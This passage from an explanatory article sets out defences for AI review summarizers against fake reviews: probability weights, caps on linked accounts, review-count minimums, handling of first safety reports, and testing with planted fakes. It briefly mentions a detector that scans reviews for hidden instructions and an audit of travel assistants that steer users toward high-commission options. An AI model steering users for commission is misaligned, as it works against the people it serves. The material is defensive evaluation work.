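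The test wouldn't reveal this either, because it uses the summary of all the reviews as its standard. If fakes have distorted that summary, a subset scores well by reproducing the distortion. Training for fairness and stating the counts also reproduce it, since an accurate count of reviews that call the lid excellent would include ten fakes that say so.

### Weighting reviews by the chance that they are genuine

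The summarizer therefore needs an estimate of how trustworthy each review is. If *w*ᵢ is the estimated chance that review *i* is genuine, and *x*ᵢ is 1 if the review is favorable about a theme and 0 if it is unfavorable, the weighted positive share is

Σ*w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ / Σ*w*ᵢ

with both sums covering every review that mentions the theme.

Suppose a detector flags 70% of the kettle's 20 fakes and 10% of its 80 genuine reviews. It has then flagged 14 fakes and eight genuine reviews, so a flagged review has a 36% chance of being genuine. Of the 78 reviews it doesn't flag, 72 are genuine, or 92%. If the summarizer weights each review by its chance of being genuine, the fakes' share of the total weight falls from 20% to 13%, and the average rating falls from 4.12 to 4.05, compared with 3.9 for the genuine reviews alone.

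The effect on a single theme can matter more. Suppose ten of the fakes praise the lid, while two genuine customers praise it and eight complain that it leaks. The detector flags seven of the ten fakes and one of the complaints. The table includes a cap, explained below, that counts the seven flagged fakes as one review because their accounts are linked.

| How the summarizer counts mentions of the lid | Positive | Negative | Positive share |
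|---|---|---|---|
| All equally | 12 | 8 | 60% |
| Weighted by chance of being genuine | 7.2 | 6.8 | 51% |
| Weighted, with linked accounts capped | 5.6 | 6.8 | 45% |
| Flagged reviews ignored | 5 | 7 | 42% |
| Only genuine reviews (the correct answer) | 2 | 8 | 20% |

Weighting alone isn't enough to make the negative mentions of the lid outnumber the positive ones. The weights reflect the kettle's reviews as a whole, of which 20% are fake, but half of the reviews that mention the lid are fake. A better system would also check whether an unusually large share of the praise for each theme comes from flagged accounts.

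Ignoring flagged reviews, as Apple does with those its filter marks as fraudulent, brings the summary closer to real opinion here. But it also leaves out honest customers whom the detector flags by mistake, while giving flagged reviews less weight preserves some of those customers' influence. A platform could ignore reviews that are almost certainly fake and give less weight to doubtful ones.

Weighting reviews has a precedent in Amazon's star ratings, which the company says give more weight to recent reviews, verified purchases and other signs of authenticity. Amazon doesn't say whether its summaries use the same weights.

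The weights should rest mainly on accounts, payments and shared reviewers, because language models can imitate genuine wording.

### Caps, counts and silence

A cap limits the total weight of a group of linked reviews. If the cap is *C*, the group counts for Σ*w*ᵢ or *C*, whichever is smaller. In the kettle example, the seven linked fakes have a combined weight of about 2.5, so a cap of 1 reduces their influence by more than half.

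The summary should also show how many reviews support each point and link to them. *End-to-End Aspect-Guided Review Summarization at Scale* (Boytsov, DeGenova and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar system at Wayfair, an online furniture shop. The system finds a product's five most common themes and lets shoppers click on each one to see the reviews that mention it. If there are more than 200 reviews, it draws a random sample in proportion to how often each theme appears with each sentiment. Wayfair's staff checked 341 summaries against the reviews and found no errors in 84%.

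Wang and colleagues found that customer reviews could overturn a first impression but AI summaries couldn't, so links to the reviews matter. However, a link to the favorable reviews of the kettle's lid would lead mostly to fake ones. The shop should put the most trustworthy reviews first and include both favorable and unfavorable ones.

A summarizer should make weaker claims when there are few reviews. Suppose 12 reviewers mention durability and five of them are favorable. Even if all 12 are genuine, the share of similar reviewers who are satisfied could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 70%. "Opinions on durability are divided" is a reasonable summary, but a red label marking durability as negative would overstate the evidence.

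A summarizer shouldn't summarize a product that has too few reviews. Wayfair waits until a product has ten, but a seller with seven genuine reviews can reach that number by buying three. A minimum based on the reviews' total weight would be harder to exploit. With the weights above, seven unflagged genuine reviews and three flagged fakes add up to about 7.5, which would fall short of a minimum of ten.

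### What the safeguards cost

A shop may lose few sales by withholding summaries. In a three-week randomized experiment covering 493,208 products, Wayfair's summaries and clickable themes raised the purchase rate by only 0.5%. Wang and Wang estimated a 16% rise in sales for Amazon, but a randomized experiment is stronger evidence. The effect could still be larger for products with few reviews, which is also when shoppers most need information. Choi, Kim and Seo estimate that when reviews are scarce, one more review can cut the return rate by up to 11.9%. A shop that withholds the summary should therefore make the individual reviews easy to find.

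Caps can undercount genuine agreement. If a bad batch of kettles leaks, 30 customers may write nearly the same complaint in the same week. A cap that groups reviews by wording and timing could count all 30 as one. The cap should therefore apply fully only when the accounts are also linked, for instance because they have reviewed the same unrelated products. Near-identical wording from unconnected customers is a reason to investigate, but they may have used the same words because there are few ways to describe a leaking lid.

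Detectors also flag honest customers' reviews. Zendel and colleagues found that one commercial detector flagged 8% of genuine reviews, although it was checking for hidden instructions rather than fraud. Suppose the kettle's seller had bought no fakes and the detector flagged eight of the 80 genuine reviews. If the platform used the same weights, each flagged review would count for about 39% as much as each of the others.

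This wouldn't change the summary much if the mistakes were random. But if four of the eight flagged reviews were complaints about the lid, perhaps because unhappy customers often open an account just to complain, those complaints would fall from 10% of the total weight to about 7%. Platforms should therefore estimate the fraud rate separately for each product or seller and check whether their detectors flag complaints more often than praise.

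Publishing the rules would let outside researchers check them, but it would also help fakers. A seller who knows the cap will spread fake reviews across unconnected accounts, and one who knows the minimum weight will buy just enough of them to reach it. A reasonable compromise is to publish the kinds of evidence that count and the system's error rates, keep the exact thresholds private, and let approved auditors see everything.

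### The first report of a danger

Requiring corroboration stopped nearly all of the false safety warnings in tests, but it can also hold back a true one. This is the most serious drawback, and Zendel and colleagues haven't measured how often it would matter.

The wait for a second report could be long. Suppose the kettle's handle comes off for one buyer in 200, and half of those buyers write a review. If the kettle gets six reviews a week and 9% of buyers write one, the shop sells about 67 kettles a week. The second report would come about six weeks after the first, on average. In that time the shop would sell 400 more kettles, and about two of them would lose their handles.

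The summary should therefore show the first report as unconfirmed, for example with "One buyer reports that the handle came off while the kettle was full. We are checking this." The shop can verify the purchase, ask the customer for a photo, and ask other recent buyers about the handle without waiting for them to write reviews.

This lets rivals display a false alarm prominently, and some shoppers will avoid the kettle even if the summary says the report is unconfirmed. Showing only reports from verified purchases would make such attacks more expensive. A deadline for the shop's investigation would limit the damage to an honest seller. Some false alarms would still get through, but that seems better than hiding every danger until a second person gets hurt.

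### Testing a summarizer with planted fakes

A platform could measure how well all this works by adding known fakes to a private copy of its reviews. Recomputing a summary without suspicious reviews shows how much influence they had, but not whether they were fake. With planted fakes, the platform knows the answer in advance. The test could work like this:

1. Copy the reviews of several hundred products that show little sign of fraud.
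2. Summarize each set several times, and record the theme labels and the star rating that the summary implies.
3. Add fake reviews to the copy, complete with accounts, purchase records and dates, and run the whole system on it, including the fraud detector.
4. Summarize the reviews again and measure how far the labels and the implied rating move.
5. Repeat the test with the same number of genuine reviews that the platform had held back.

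The result could be the change in the summary's implied rating divided by the change in a plain star average. A summarizer that resists fraud better than a plain average should score below 1. For the kettle, adding 20 fakes to 80 genuine reviews raises the plain average by 0.22 stars. If fake and genuine reviews mention Amazon's themes at the rates Zhai and Ching found, an unprotected summary's implied rating rises by about 0.35 stars, a ratio of 1.6. With the imperfect detector's weights, it rises by about 0.25 stars, a ratio of 1.1. That detector would only roughly cancel the extra influence that fakes get from mentioning more themes.

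*TourMart* (2026) proposes a similar audit for travel assistants. The audit produces one number for how strongly an assistant steers travelers toward options that pay the company a higher commission, which a compliance officer can report to the board. It also checks the test messages for faults that could distort the result, such as repetitive templates. A review platform would need to check its test reviews in the same way, because clumsy fakes would make its summarizer look safer than it is.

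Testing with held-back genuine reviews is essential because a summarizer whose output never changed would resist every fake but also ignore real customers. The platform should also add early danger reports about products that manufacturers later recalled, and count how many appear in the summary. A system that blocks 95% of false warnings is useful if it still shows 90% of true ones, but dangerous if it blocks the true ones too.

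The hardest part of the test is making the fake reviewers' accounts realistic. The platform could reuse the histories of fake reviewers it has already caught, but its detector is good at recognizing those. To include fakes the detector might miss, the platform could buy reviews from brokers for a test product, as Which? did with its fake business, and copy the resulting accounts and text into the private data. It would have to repeat the test whenever it changed the summarizer or the detector, and fairly often even if it changed neither, because the brokers will keep changing their methods.
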